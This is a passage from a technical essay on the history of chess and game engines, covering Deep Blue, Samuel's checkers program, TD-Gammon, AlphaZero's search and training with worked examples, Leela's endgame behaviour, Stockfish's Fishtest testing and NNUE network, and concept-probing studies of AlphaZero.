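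A reader commenting on the 2015 article argued that IBM could have altered the log files before releasing them, and that only a public demonstration would have proved that Deep Blue could find the disputed moves itself. IBM dismantled the machine without giving one. A demonstration would have been informative if Deep Blue had repeated the moves, but a failure would have proved little, because even the builders could not count on the machine to play the same move each time it faced the same position. The forum post *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch* suggested showing the log on screens during the games. This would have been easy and would have made later tampering much harder to allege, but it would also have shown Kasparov Deep Blue's analysis unless someone kept him away from the screens.

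### What later engines can settle

Albert Silver ran the position before move 36 through three leading engines of 2015, Komodo 8, Houdini 4 and Stockfish 6. All three chose 36.axb5, the Deep Blue move that had so impressed spectators. Komodo scored it at 0.84 in White's favor after about two minutes. The queen move that the spectators had predicted was also good, provided that White followed it with the bishop move instead of simply taking pawns. Komodo scored that line at 0.97, so either move could give White a large advantage.

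These results show that a computer can find 36.axb5 without human help, but not that Deep Blue found it for the reasons its designers gave, because the later engines evaluate and search differently. A direct test would have been to remove the credit for rooks on closed files and run Deep Blue on the same positions many times to see how often its moves changed. The builders had that kind of control over the bug, which Hoane could repair in the code. For game 2, they could name a feature that favoured the moves, which is a good reason to believe that it mattered but doesn't measure how much.

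Only Deep Blue's team could explain either of the two famous moves, and only after the game. Kasparov could not have found a fault in the time control from the moves on the board, and the log he eventually received contained nothing about rooks on closed files. The two moves are also a poor sample of the hundreds that Deep Blue played against him, because they became famous for looking strange. Nobody asked the builders to explain the ordinary ones.

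## How engines learned to play from their own games

Deep Blue's builders kept expanding its evaluation by adding whatever they noticed it lacked. Other researchers gave their programs less knowledge of the game and tried to have them learn the rest by playing. For decades the best hand-written engines easily beat these self-taught chess programs, which still needed hand-made features, sensible starting values or outside opponents. In 2017 AlphaZero beat Stockfish without any of those aids.

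### Programs that still needed help

The checkers program that Samuel described in 1959 set the weights in its scoring formula itself, but Samuel supplied the 38 terms it could use. It used 16 at a time, replacing those that seemed to matter little with others from the list. It learned by comparing its score for a position with the score it obtained by searching from a later position in the same game. If the later score was higher, it gave more weight to the terms that had counted in its favour earlier. Correcting a prediction to match a later prediction is now called *temporal-difference learning*.

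A program trained only to make its evaluations consistent with each other can succeed without learning anything about the game. Samuel pointed out that it might just count the squares on the board, a number that never changes and so never needs correcting. He ruled this out by fixing the value of an extra checker.

In self-play, one copy of Samuel's checkers program, Alpha, changed its weights after each move, while another, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. After 28 games people described the program as "a better-than-average player", but its learning was erratic. At least 20 different terms had held the largest weight at some point, and two had returned to the top with their signs reversed. Although Samuel had written every term, he could hardly have predicted which would matter most. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers.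 II* (1967) reported a much better program that still could not outplay masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work still left the false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, replaced the list of terms with a neural network and applied it to backgammon. One version started with random weights and received only the number of checkers at each location, with no hand-made features. After 200,000 games against itself, it played at a strong intermediate level. Tesauro then added hand-made features from an earlier program, which greatly improved the results. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

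TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which should have been too inaccurate for choosing between good moves. Tesauro thought the program could still rank moves correctly because the candidate positions on any one turn are very similar, so the network's errors are about the same for all of them. He also thought the dice helped by forcing the program into varied positions. In a game without chance, a program that plays itself might see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself.

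Early results in chess were poor. Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess, whose network took 175 hand-made features as input, won 13% of its games against the free program GNU Chess (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Thrun blamed the network's slowness, since it took about a hundred times as long to evaluate a position as a simple weighted sum did.

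Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *KnightCap*, went back to a weighted sum. They wrote the features, gave the pieces conventional values and set every other weight to zero. KnightCap then played people and programs on an internet chess server, and in three days and 308 games its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, the level of a human master. The team also tested what it could leave out:

- Without outside opponents: a copy that learned from 600 games against itself scored only 11% against the version trained online.
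- Without sensible piece values: a copy that started with every weight equal to a pawn began at about 1250 and gained only 300 points in more than 1,000 online games.

Lai's *Giraffe* (2015) got further with self-play. The engine's network received 363 numbers describing the board, such as where each piece stood, how far the queens, rooks and bishops could move, and the least valuable attacker and defender of each square. The network started from an evaluation that counted only material. Lai took 5 million positions from computer games, made a random legal move in each, and had Giraffe play against itself for 12 moves from there. The random moves added the variety that dice give in backgammon. In about 72 hours of training, Giraffe's score on a set of 1,500 strategic problems rose from about 6,000 to 9,500 out of 15,000. It played at about the level of an International Master, the title below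 grandmaster, but was still far weaker than the top engines.

Lai gave Giraffe no list of strategic principles, but he used Stockfish to decide which facts about the board the network should receive. He trained networks to imitate Stockfish's hand-written evaluation and compared how well different descriptions of the board worked. Two years later he co-authored the AlphaZero paper.

### AlphaZero's network and search

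AlphaZero is a general version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its network takes a chess position, written $s$, and computes two outputs together:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

$f$ is the network and $\theta$ is the set of its weights. The policy output $\mathbf{p}$ gives each legal move a probability. The value output $v$ predicts the result for the side to move, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), with 0 for a draw.

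The network guides a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a tree of positions one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program includes the value in the running average of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. Despite the name "Monte Carlo", AlphaZero does not finish games with random moves the way older programs of this type did.

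At each position on the way down, the program picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + C\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the simulations that have tried move $a$ from position $s$, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy output gave to the move. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $N(s)$ is the number of times it has tried any move from the position. $C$ sets the weight of the second part of the formula, which is a bonus for moves that have a high $P(s,a)$ but that the search has not explored much.

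Suppose White can choose between moves A and B, the search has run 16 simulations, and $C$ is 1.

| Move | Visits | Average value | Policy probability | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| B | 4 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

A has the better average and the higher probability, but the next simulation tries B because B has had fewer visits. If that simulation also returns 0.10, B's total falls to 0.37 and A's rises to 0.39, so the search goes back to A. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

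AlphaZero averages the scores of many positions, while minimax relies on the score of a single final position. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the network's scores are sometimes badly wrong. Minimax tends to pick out the largest errors, whereas averaging partly cancels them. Averaging also makes a move harder to explain. With minimax, a programmer can at least point to the position whose score decided the move, but an AlphaZero move depends on the combined scores of thousands of positions.

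### What the network learns from a game

AlphaZero's training began with random weights. The program played both sides, running 800 simulations for each move, and stored three things for every position: the position itself, the share of visits that each move had received, and the final result of the game. It then adjusted the network to make this number, called the *loss*, smaller:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

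- $z$ is the result of the game for the side to move: +1, 0 or −1. The first term is therefore the squared error of the value output $v$.
- $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the list of visit shares. The superscript $\top$ means that the program multiplies each share by the logarithm of the matching probability in $\mathbf{p}$ and adds up the products. With the minus sign, the term is smallest when the policy output matches the visit shares.
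- $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and $c$ is a small constant. This term discourages very large weights.

For a worked example, take a position in which the network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and predicted a result of 0.2. The search then spent 200 of its 800 simulations on A and 600 on B, so the visit shares are 0.25 and 0.75. The side to move went on to win, so $z$ is 1. Leaving out the term for large weights, the loss is

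$$(1-0.2)^2 - (0.25\ln 0.6 + 0.75\ln 0.4) = 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.$$

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose training could adjust the outputs directly, with a step size of 0.2, AlphaZero's starting rate. The slope of the loss with respect to $v$ is $-2(z-v)$, or −1.6, so $v$ rises by 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32. The network computes its probabilities from a raw score for each move, and the slope for each raw score is the move's probability minus its visit share. That is +0.35 for A and −0.35 for B, so A's raw score falls by 0.07 and B's rises by the same amount.

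| Output | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted result | 1 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Probability of A | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Probability of B | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Loss | | 1.45 | 1.00 |

The next search from this position would start B with a slightly higher probability and visit it more often early on. Training the network to imitate the search improves the network, which in turn improves later searches.

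AlphaZero's training cannot adjust the network's outputs for one position alone. Every position shares the same weights, and each training step averages the corrections from 4,096 positions, so training on one game also changes the evaluation of unrelated positions. Deep Blue's team could raise the values for pawn shelter and know what they had changed, but no step of AlphaZero's training makes a change that can be identified in chess terms like that. Researchers did later find some familiar chess concepts in the trained network.

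Training on the game result also removes the danger Samuel had worried about. A network that gave every position the same value would be perfectly consistent, but it would still incur the error $(z-v)^2$, because the rules of chess determine $z$. To vary its training games, AlphaZero chose moves at random in proportion to how often the search had visited them, and added random noise to the policy probabilities at the start of each search.

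AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and produced 44 million games. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. KnightCap's failed attempt at self-play lasted 600 games. AlphaZero also had a far larger network, a different search and deliberate randomness, so comparing the two does not show which change made self-play work.

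### The matches against Stockfish

In the 2017 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 25 of its 50 games with White but only 3 of its 50 with Black.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, said the result meant little by itself because the version of Stockfish was a year old and its settings were strange. Each engine had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its code for deciding when to spend extra time on a difficult position. It ran on 64 threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already searched. Silver and colleagues describe opening books (stored sets of good first moves) and endgame tablebases as normal parts of a chess engine, but their list of Stockfish's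 match settings includes neither. The two programs also ran on such different hardware that nobody could say whether the contest was equal.

VentureBeat reported that the journal *Science* accepted the work after months of revisions. The published version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), includes a longer match that addressed most of the objections.

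| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tablebases for Stockfish | Not listed | Yes |

AlphaZero also won every match that DeepMind set up against a newer development version of Stockfish, against a version with a strong opening book, and from the starting positions of a computer championship.

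The critics were right that the conditions mattered. AlphaZero's score against Stockfish fell from 64%, a lead of about 100 Elo points, to 57%, a lead of about 50. Some of the fall may come from the longer thinking time, which usually produces more draws, so the difference does not show exactly how much the earlier settings had weakened Stockfish. But AlphaZero, which had learned chess from its own games, was still stronger than the best hand-written engine of the time, at least on the hardware DeepMind chose. Outsiders could not check this because DeepMind never released AlphaZero.

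### What people still decided

DeepMind (2018) described AlphaZero's algorithms as knowing "nothing about the game beyond the basic rules". That is fair as a description of its chess knowledge, since nobody told it that a queen is worth more than a pawn. People still made many choices that shaped what it learned:

- The rules. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of chess, which it used to generate legal moves and recognise the end of a game.
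- The input. The network received the last eight positions as 8 × 8 grids, along with castling rights, repetitions and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move.
- The shape of the network. Its layers suit a grid, which fits Go more naturally than chess, where a queen can cross the whole board in one move.
- The search. People wrote the formula for selecting moves and set the number of simulations and the amount of noise.
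- The reward. People decided that a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and that very long training games count as draws.

Some of these choices mattered less than others. When the team replaced the grid that describes moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same. The team also used nearly the same settings for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, which is good evidence that nobody had hidden chess expertise in them. The trained networks were less general than the settings, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

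The list also indicates what an outsider could predict about a self-taught engine. An outsider can read the reward and the rules in a minute but can't read the weights at all, so any prediction has to start from what the designers asked for.

### Leela's long wins

Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0) follows AlphaZero's published method. Volunteers' computers supply its training games, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, rather than a large bank of TPUs. Leela became one of the two strongest engines in the world and beat Stockfish in the season 17 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). For the season 21 final, *Leela Chess Zero vs Stockfish* lists Leela at 3623 and Stockfish at 3639. Leela's success answered doubts about AlphaZero better than another DeepMind match could have, because anyone could download Leela and play against it.

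Only some of Leela's networks are strictly self-taught. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) distinguishes Leela's T networks, which learn from their own games as AlphaZero did, from its J networks, which learn from records of games that T networks played. The J networks are stronger, and the project enters them in tournaments.

OliverBr, who wrote another chess engine, reported in the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* that Leela outplayed Stockfish 11 in the middlegame on his computer but then gave away pieces for nothing in endgames it was certain to win. It played properly only when the 50-move rule was about to apply. This rule lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Other users in the thread called the habit "trolling".

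This behaviour follows from the objective, although nobody asked for it. A win counts +1 whether it takes 5 moves or 80. Suppose Leela can promote a pawn now, or move its king back and forth for ten moves and promote later. If both plans win, a well-trained network gives both a value close to +1. The average values in the search formula are then almost equal, and the choice depends on the policy probabilities and on tiny errors in the value output. Leela can also give away a knight and still score +1, if the remaining pieces win. The value of aimless moves drops only as the fiftieth move approaches, because further delay then leads to a draw. This matches OliverBr's description.

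A contributor to *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly* argued that there was nothing to fix, since chess awards one point for any win. The contributor wrote that Leela would learn to win faster if the rules gave 1.1 points for winning in 90 moves and 1.2 for winning in 80. This explanation can be tested by changing what counts as success and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

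Samuel had met the same problem in 1959. Two kings nearly always beat one in checkers, so when his program looked ahead from such a position, every path led to another winning position and the scores gave no advantage to moves that made progress. He reduced the size of each score slightly for every move between it and the current position, so that the program favored quick wins and slow losses. He called this a "sense of direction", and wrote that several early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked it. Someone who knew his paper could have predicted Leela's long wins from the reward alone.

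Leela's developers added a third output to the network, called *moves-left*, which predicts how many half-moves remain in the game. The network learns this from training games, whose true length is known once they end. When Leela is clearly winning, the search adds a bonus to moves that should end the game sooner, and when it is losing, to moves that should prolong it. The network learns the estimate, but people chose to favor shorter wins and decided how much to favor them. They have to keep the bonus small, because a large one could lead the engine to choose a quick but risky win over a slow and certain one.

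## How Stockfish replaced its hand-written evaluation

Stockfish still had a hand-written evaluation when it lost to AlphaZero in 2017. Its developers added a neural network in August 2020 and deleted the hand-written code in July 2023. They work in public, so anyone can compare what a developer expected from a change with the results of the test games.

### How Fishtest judges a change

Fishtest, the project's testing system, uses volunteers' computers to play games between the current Stockfish and a copy with one proposed change. The change normally has to pass a test with 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move, and then another with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move.

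Nobody fixes the number of games in advance. Fishtest uses a *sequential probability ratio test*, which Stockfish's *Fishtest FAQ* describes as a way to compare two hypotheses with the fewest games on average. In the usual short test, the hypotheses are that the change gains nothing and that it gains 2 points. As results arrive, Fishtest recalculates the log-likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LLR} = \ln\frac{\text{probability of these results if the gain is 2}}{\text{probability of these results if the gain is 0}}.$$

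The change passes if this number reaches 2.94 and fails if it drops to −2.94. These bounds depend on the risk of error that testers accept. An example on TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers, sets that risk at 5% each way, which gives ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94. A change therefore passes when the results are 19 times as probable if it gains 2 points as if it gains 0. The points are in *normalised Elo*, which adjusts for how much results vary. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, this keeps the expected length of a test from depending on how often the engines draw.

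A standard approximation gives the chance that a change will pass. If its true gain is $x$ and the two hypotheses are $a$ and $b$, the chance is

$$\frac{1}{1+19^{-(2x-a-b)/(b-a)}}.$$

The long test uses 0.5 and 2.5 as its hypotheses. For changes that gain equally at both speeds, the formula gives these figures:

| True gain | Passes the short test | Passes the long test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
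| 0 | 5% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 | over 99% | 99% | 99% |

Useless changes almost never pass, but most changes worth 1 point also fail. For simplifications, which remove code, the developers use bounds of −1.75 and 0.25 instead. With these bounds, a simplification that doesn't affect strength passes each test about 90% of the time.

### How well developers foresee the results

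If developers could reliably predict the effects of their own ideas, most proposals would pass. Neither the project's testing guide nor its FAQ gives the pass rate, and a raw count would mix new ideas with further attempts at old ones. The testing rules are better evidence. The FAQ limits an idea to four or five attempts, however confident its author is, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A useless change has a 5% chance of passing the short test each time, and a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

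Developers sometimes reverse each other's decisions. Stockfish's guide gives the example of a change that removed a pawn-count term that had only recently been restored to the formula for scaling the network's output. Fishtest played about 129,000 games before the removal passed both tests. In early 2020, the project also reversed five changes it had accepted, according to TalkChess' *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches* (2020).

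Many improvements are too small to notice by watching games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230715-0716* (2023), from a website that reprints the developers' notes on each version, records a retuning of some constants. Testing the change took 173,632 short games and 277,644 long ones, and the retuned version led by only about 1 Elo point in each test.

For that kind of tuning, Fishtest can choose the values itself. It plays a small match between two copies, one with the constant raised by an amount $c$ and the other with it lowered by $c$. It then moves the constant toward the winner:

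$$\text{new value} = \text{old value} + c\,r\,(\text{wins} - \text{losses}),$$

where $r$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the constant is 100, $c$ is 10 and $r$ is 0.02. If the copy playing with 110 wins one game more than the copy playing with 90, the constant rises to 100.2. After thousands of such matches, a developer has a better number but no chess argument for it. The project had tuned its hand-written evaluation on Fishtest as well. Its authors knew what each term was for, but a weight could be whatever had won the most games.

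Speed is an exception, because developers have a formula for it. Stockfish's *Useful data* estimates that running 1% faster gains 2.1 Elo points in short games and 1.43 in long ones. A change described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260610-0640* (2026) made the engine about 2.5% faster on its author's computer, so the formula for short games predicts a gain of about 5 points. The measured gain was 4.6 points in a test of 23,328 games. The agreement is a little less close than it looks because, according to the FAQ, measured gains are biased upward for changes that pass. Lucky changes are more likely to pass, and the gains of individual changes usually add up to more than the improvement in the whole engine.

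### How NNUE works

Stockfish's search relies on speed, so it needed a much faster network than AlphaZero's. Yu Nasu had designed one for shogi, and *Stockfish NNUE* reports that a programmer called Nodchip adapted it to Stockfish 10 in 2019 as a proof of concept. The name NNUE reverses the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network".

Each input to the network is a yes-or-no fact about one piece and one king, such as "White's king is on g1 and a white knight is on f3". According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish 14 has 45,056 possible inputs for each side, from 64 king squares, 64 squares for the other piece and 11 kinds of piece. The 11 kinds are pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens in each colour, plus a single kind for kings. At most 32 of a side's inputs can be true at once.

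The network's first layer has a list of 520 weights for every input. To describe a position from one side's point of view, the program adds up the lists for the inputs that are true. It keeps this running total, called the *accumulator*, in memory. If White then moves the knight from f3 to e5, the program only has to subtract one list and add another:

$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{old}} - \mathbf{w}(\text{Kg1, Nf3}) + \mathbf{w}(\text{Kg1, Ne5}).$$

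With 30 pieces on the board, adding up the lists from scratch takes 30 × 520 = 15,600 operations for each side, while the update takes 1,040. After a capture, the program also subtracts the captured piece's list. Moving a king changes every input for that king's side, so the program has to rebuild that side's total. Much smaller layers then turn the two totals into an evaluation.

This shortcut suits alpha-beta search, which follows one line to its end before going back to try another, so each position usually differs from the last by only a move or so. Lombardo explains in a thesis on these networks that they exploit this order. Stockfish's developers report that an ordinary processor evaluates the network in less than a microsecond, and that a graphics chip, which is efficient with large batches, would be a poor fit for the search.

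A reader can understand every input to this network, but the weights are harder to understand. The first layer of the Stockfish 14 network has 45,056 × 520 weights, or about 23 million, while Deep Blue's team had 8,150 values to set. Each weight belongs to a particular piece, square and king position, but it contributes to one of 520 totals that nobody gave a meaning.

### From two evaluations to one

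Before adopting NNUE, the developers tested it against the hand-written evaluation in two fixed-length matches. With the network, Stockfish won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a lead of 93 Elo points. In 40,000 longer games on eight processor threads, the lead was 89 points. Although the engine searched only about half as many positions per second with NNUE, the better evaluations more than made up for the lost depth.

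Stockfish 12, released later that year, used the network by default but kept the old evaluation. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (Doggers) gives an estimated gain of about 130 Elo points over Stockfish 11. The engine relied on the hand-written evaluation less and less over the next three years, and by 2023 used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that a quick, rough score was good enough.

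The message that accompanied the deletion of the hand-written evaluation, which Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reprints, calls it "probably the best of its class". It also says the code made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish, had become unimportant for playing strength and was not worth maintaining. The developers had kept it partly in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network or ideas for the search, but it had not.

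They measured the cost in three matches of 100,000 games each. In one, the version without the old code won 24,916 games, lost 25,592 and drew 49,492. Its share of the points was

$$S = \frac{24{,}916 + 49{,}492/2}{100{,}000} = 0.49662,$$

and the corresponding Elo difference is

$$400\log_{10}\frac{S}{1-S} = 400\log_{10}\frac{0.49662}{0.50338} = -2.35.$$

The margin of error was 1.1 points. Fishtest keeps it that small by playing each opening twice, with the engines swapping colours. If the opening strongly favours White, each engine may win once, and the pair counts as even. Treating the 100,000 games as unrelated would give a margin of about 1.5, and the developers would need almost twice as many games to reach 1.1. The other two matches gave losses of 1.74 and 1.70.

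A commenter in GitHub's *About removal of classical evaluation* objected that the deletion would have failed the project's own test for simplifications, and was almost certainly right. In normalised Elo, the three losses were 4.62, 3.72 and 3.95. A simplification that loses 1.75 has a 5% chance of passing one test, and one that loses 3.72 has less than a 0.1% chance. The maintainers openly accepted the loss in exchange for a smaller program, a judgement about maintenance that more games could not have settled.

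The loss of 2 points reflects what the old code still contributed when the network did nearly all the evaluation. The project's documentation, as quoted on Lichess, gives a much larger gap, with the old evaluation about 250 points weaker than the network, because it compares an engine using only the old evaluation with one using the network.

Secondary sources also disagree about the date. The same passage puts the removal in August 2023, and Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish* attributes it to Stockfish 16. But the developers removed the code on 11 July, after Stockfish 16 came out on 30 June. According to Stockfish's release notes, the first release without hand-written evaluation was 16.1, in 2024.

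The maintainers had suggested that deleting the hand-written evaluation might lead someone to develop a faster, less accurate network for some positions. They were right, and version 16.1 had a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to decide. A commenter in the GitHub discussion said that this network did the old evaluation's job and was worth more Elo. The developers retired it in Stockfish 19 because it had performed poorly in some positions.

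### What players and teachers lost

The old evaluation was a sum of named terms, such as mobility and king safety, so the program could print how much each one added to a position's score. The developers also had a spreadsheet estimating each term's worth in Elo points. Once the code was removed, Stockfish could no longer show how much each term contributed to a score. Soszynski (2023), in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, asked on TalkChess what the switch for turning off the network now did, and learned that it no longer existed.

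In the same thread, amchess, who develops a version of Stockfish called ShashChess, called the removal "a very bad idea". He said the old evaluation had about a dozen factors that matched those in strategy books. A programmer could turn some of them off to imitate a player at a certain level, whereas Stockfish's handicap mode only made random mistakes more often. A student could also compare the two evaluations to see where the network departed from familiar principles. He called NNUE a black box, a combination of thousands of factors with unknown weights.

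Anyone can download the network and read its weights, but amchess lacked weights that corresponded to ideas he could teach. Someone can still take a knight off the board and see how the network's score changes, but the network has no setting that turns off king safety.

syzygy replied that people who wanted the old evaluation could use an old version of Stockfish, or keep the code in a version of their own. Official releases had never let users adjust its weights anyway. In syzygy's view, the project's purpose was to make Stockfish stronger, and other engines could serve as teaching tools. amchess kept the old code in ShashChess for its handicap mode.

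The old evaluation was useful for teaching, and syzygy's answer preserves most of that value, with some inconvenience. But it had stopped being a reliable explanation of Stockfish's moves well before 2023. A printout from Stockfish 15 might show a better king-safety score for White, but the engine had usually chosen its move with the network, which had no king-safety term. Even before 2020, the printout covered only one position's score and not the search.

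Another user in the thread, Eduard, showed how much the evaluation could matter by building two programs with the same search. One used the old mixture of evaluations and the other used only the network. In one position, the first program captured a knight with White's queen and, after 38 seconds, evaluated the position as badly losing for White. The second found a rook move and evaluated the position as equal after 3 seconds. Eduard chose the positions, so they don't measure overall strength, but changing only the evaluation is a good way to find out what caused a move.

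### Where people still make the choices

Two years after the developers gave up on finding new inputs in the old code, they added inputs that a chess teacher would recognise. *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (sscg13, 2025) describes these *threat inputs*, each of which represents a pair of pieces where the first attacks the square of the second. For example, one might record that a white knight on e5 attacks a black queen on d7. Earlier networks had to compute such relations from the positions of the pieces. The idea reached Stockfish through other engines, including Monty, and took more than half a year and 11,000 chat messages to develop.

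The new inputs passed the short test with a lead of about 2 Elo points and the long one with a lead of about 4. On ARM processors, the type found in most phones, the lead in long games was 14. The same change can therefore add much more strength on one kind of computer than on another, which makes its effect even harder to predict from the chess alone.

The threat inputs became part of Stockfish 18, but the developers soon started trimming them. In February 2026, sscg13 removed the inputs for attacks on kings (*Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, 2026). This saved 13 megabytes, and the engine still passed both tests for simplifications. An attack on a king is a check, which the search has to deal with anyway, though a person writing an evaluation by hand would be unlikely to start by removing such attacks.

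In Stockfish 19, the developers removed more of the threat inputs as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Shannon had guessed the penalty for one such pair, two pawns of the same colour on one file, whereas Stockfish's network learned in training how pairs of pawns should affect the evaluation.

People also write the search rules. The Stockfish 18 release notes mention *correction history*, which adjusts evaluations according to patterns found during the search. Together with other refinements, it helps the engine handle stalemates and fortresses, positions in which the weaker side cannot be dislodged. Other rules target known faults. Vreuls (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309*, changed the depth at which the engine may skip unpromising moves so that it would find more checkmates. The effect of such a rule is uncertain until Fishtest has tested it in games, but the person who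 wrote it can explain its purpose, and a reader can find it in the code.

The developers also have to decide how to train the network. For Stockfish 18, they introduced written recipes that link the stages of training, so that a computer can repeat the whole process automatically. They can also change one part of a recipe and compare the results. For Stockfish 19, they added *quantization-aware training*, which prepares the network for having its weights rounded to small whole numbers so that it runs fast.

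### Learning from Leela's scores

When the first NNUE networks appeared, Stockfish's searches still used the hand-written evaluation, so a network trained on their scores learned indirectly from the chess terms people had written. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (June 2021) announced that Stockfish had begun using a network trained on Leela's data. Stockfish 14's training data combined billions of positions scored by Leela with billions scored by Stockfish. Version 18's included more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and version 19 was trained entirely on Leela's scores.

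Stockfish's network learns to reproduce another engine's evaluations much faster than that engine can compute them, so Stockfish is not self-taught in AlphaZero's sense. The project has a tool for generating training games by self-play, but phhnguyen noted in *Just a curious question* that nobody had updated it for several years. Stockfish still plays itself constantly on Fishtest, where the results determine which changes are kept.

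Because Stockfish's network was trained on Leela's scores, it has probably learned Leela's regular errors, and an outsider could check by testing both on the kinds of positions Leela misjudges. Stockfish's search may still correct such an error before it affects a move. Explaining the network's score is harder, because the score depends partly on why Leela scored similar positions as it did, which Leela learned from its own games.

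## What researchers have found inside the networks

The numbers inside AlphaZero's and Leela's networks have no labels, but researchers have found recognisable chess ideas in both. In some positions, they have changed a network's move by changing the numbers that represent an idea. Most of this work is about what the network computes from a single position, before the engine searches through thousands of others.

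### Stockfish's terms in AlphaZero

Each layer of a network turns a position into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. A *probe* is a simple formula for estimating some fact about the position from one layer's activations. If a probe can accurately estimate how safe White's king is, that layer contains information about king safety in an accessible form.

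McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, which still had a hand-written evaluation. They used its terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on, as well as its total score, and they added 116 concepts of their own, including forks and pins. For each concept and each layer they fitted

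$$\hat{c} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b,$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of activations, $\hat{c}$ is the probe's estimate of the concept, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are numbers chosen to fit up to 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty on large weights made the probe rely on only a small part of the list. For concepts with a numerical value, they then measured accuracy on 30,000 other positions:

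$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c-\hat{c})^2}{\sum (c-\bar{c})^2}.$$

Here $c$ is the true value and $\bar{c}$ is its average. A perfect probe has an $r^2$ of 1, and one that always outputs the average has an $r^2$ of 0. Suppose three positions have true scores of +2, 0 and −2, and the probe outputs +1, 0 and −1. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances of the true scores from their average add up to 8, so $r^2$ is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

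For Stockfish's total score, $r^2$ was above 0.75 after ten layers in networks trained for at least 64,000 steps. Much of a hand-written evaluation can therefore be recovered from a network that learned chess only from its own games. McGrath and colleagues also tried to recover each concept directly from the network's input. Many concepts were easier to recover from the later layers than from the input, so the network's calculations had made them more accessible.

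Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard to find at any layer. Others, such as the imbalance between the two sides' pieces, were easier to recover from the early layers than from later ones. The network may use them as intermediate results, or the later layers may store them in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

The team also looked at the positions where the probe's score differed most from Stockfish's. In 12 of them, the probe's score was better for White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula did not have to account for this because the engine's search would play out the capture. AlphaZero's network seems to include some of the capture's effect in its activations.

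### When the concepts appeared

In this study, AlphaZero trained for a million steps. Accuracy for Stockfish's total score rose little before step 16,000 and levelled off at about step 128,000. Accuracy for many other concepts started to rise at around step 32,000.

McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's value output. Material became important at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. When they used only piece counts, the fitted weights approached the conventional piece values after about 128,000 steps.

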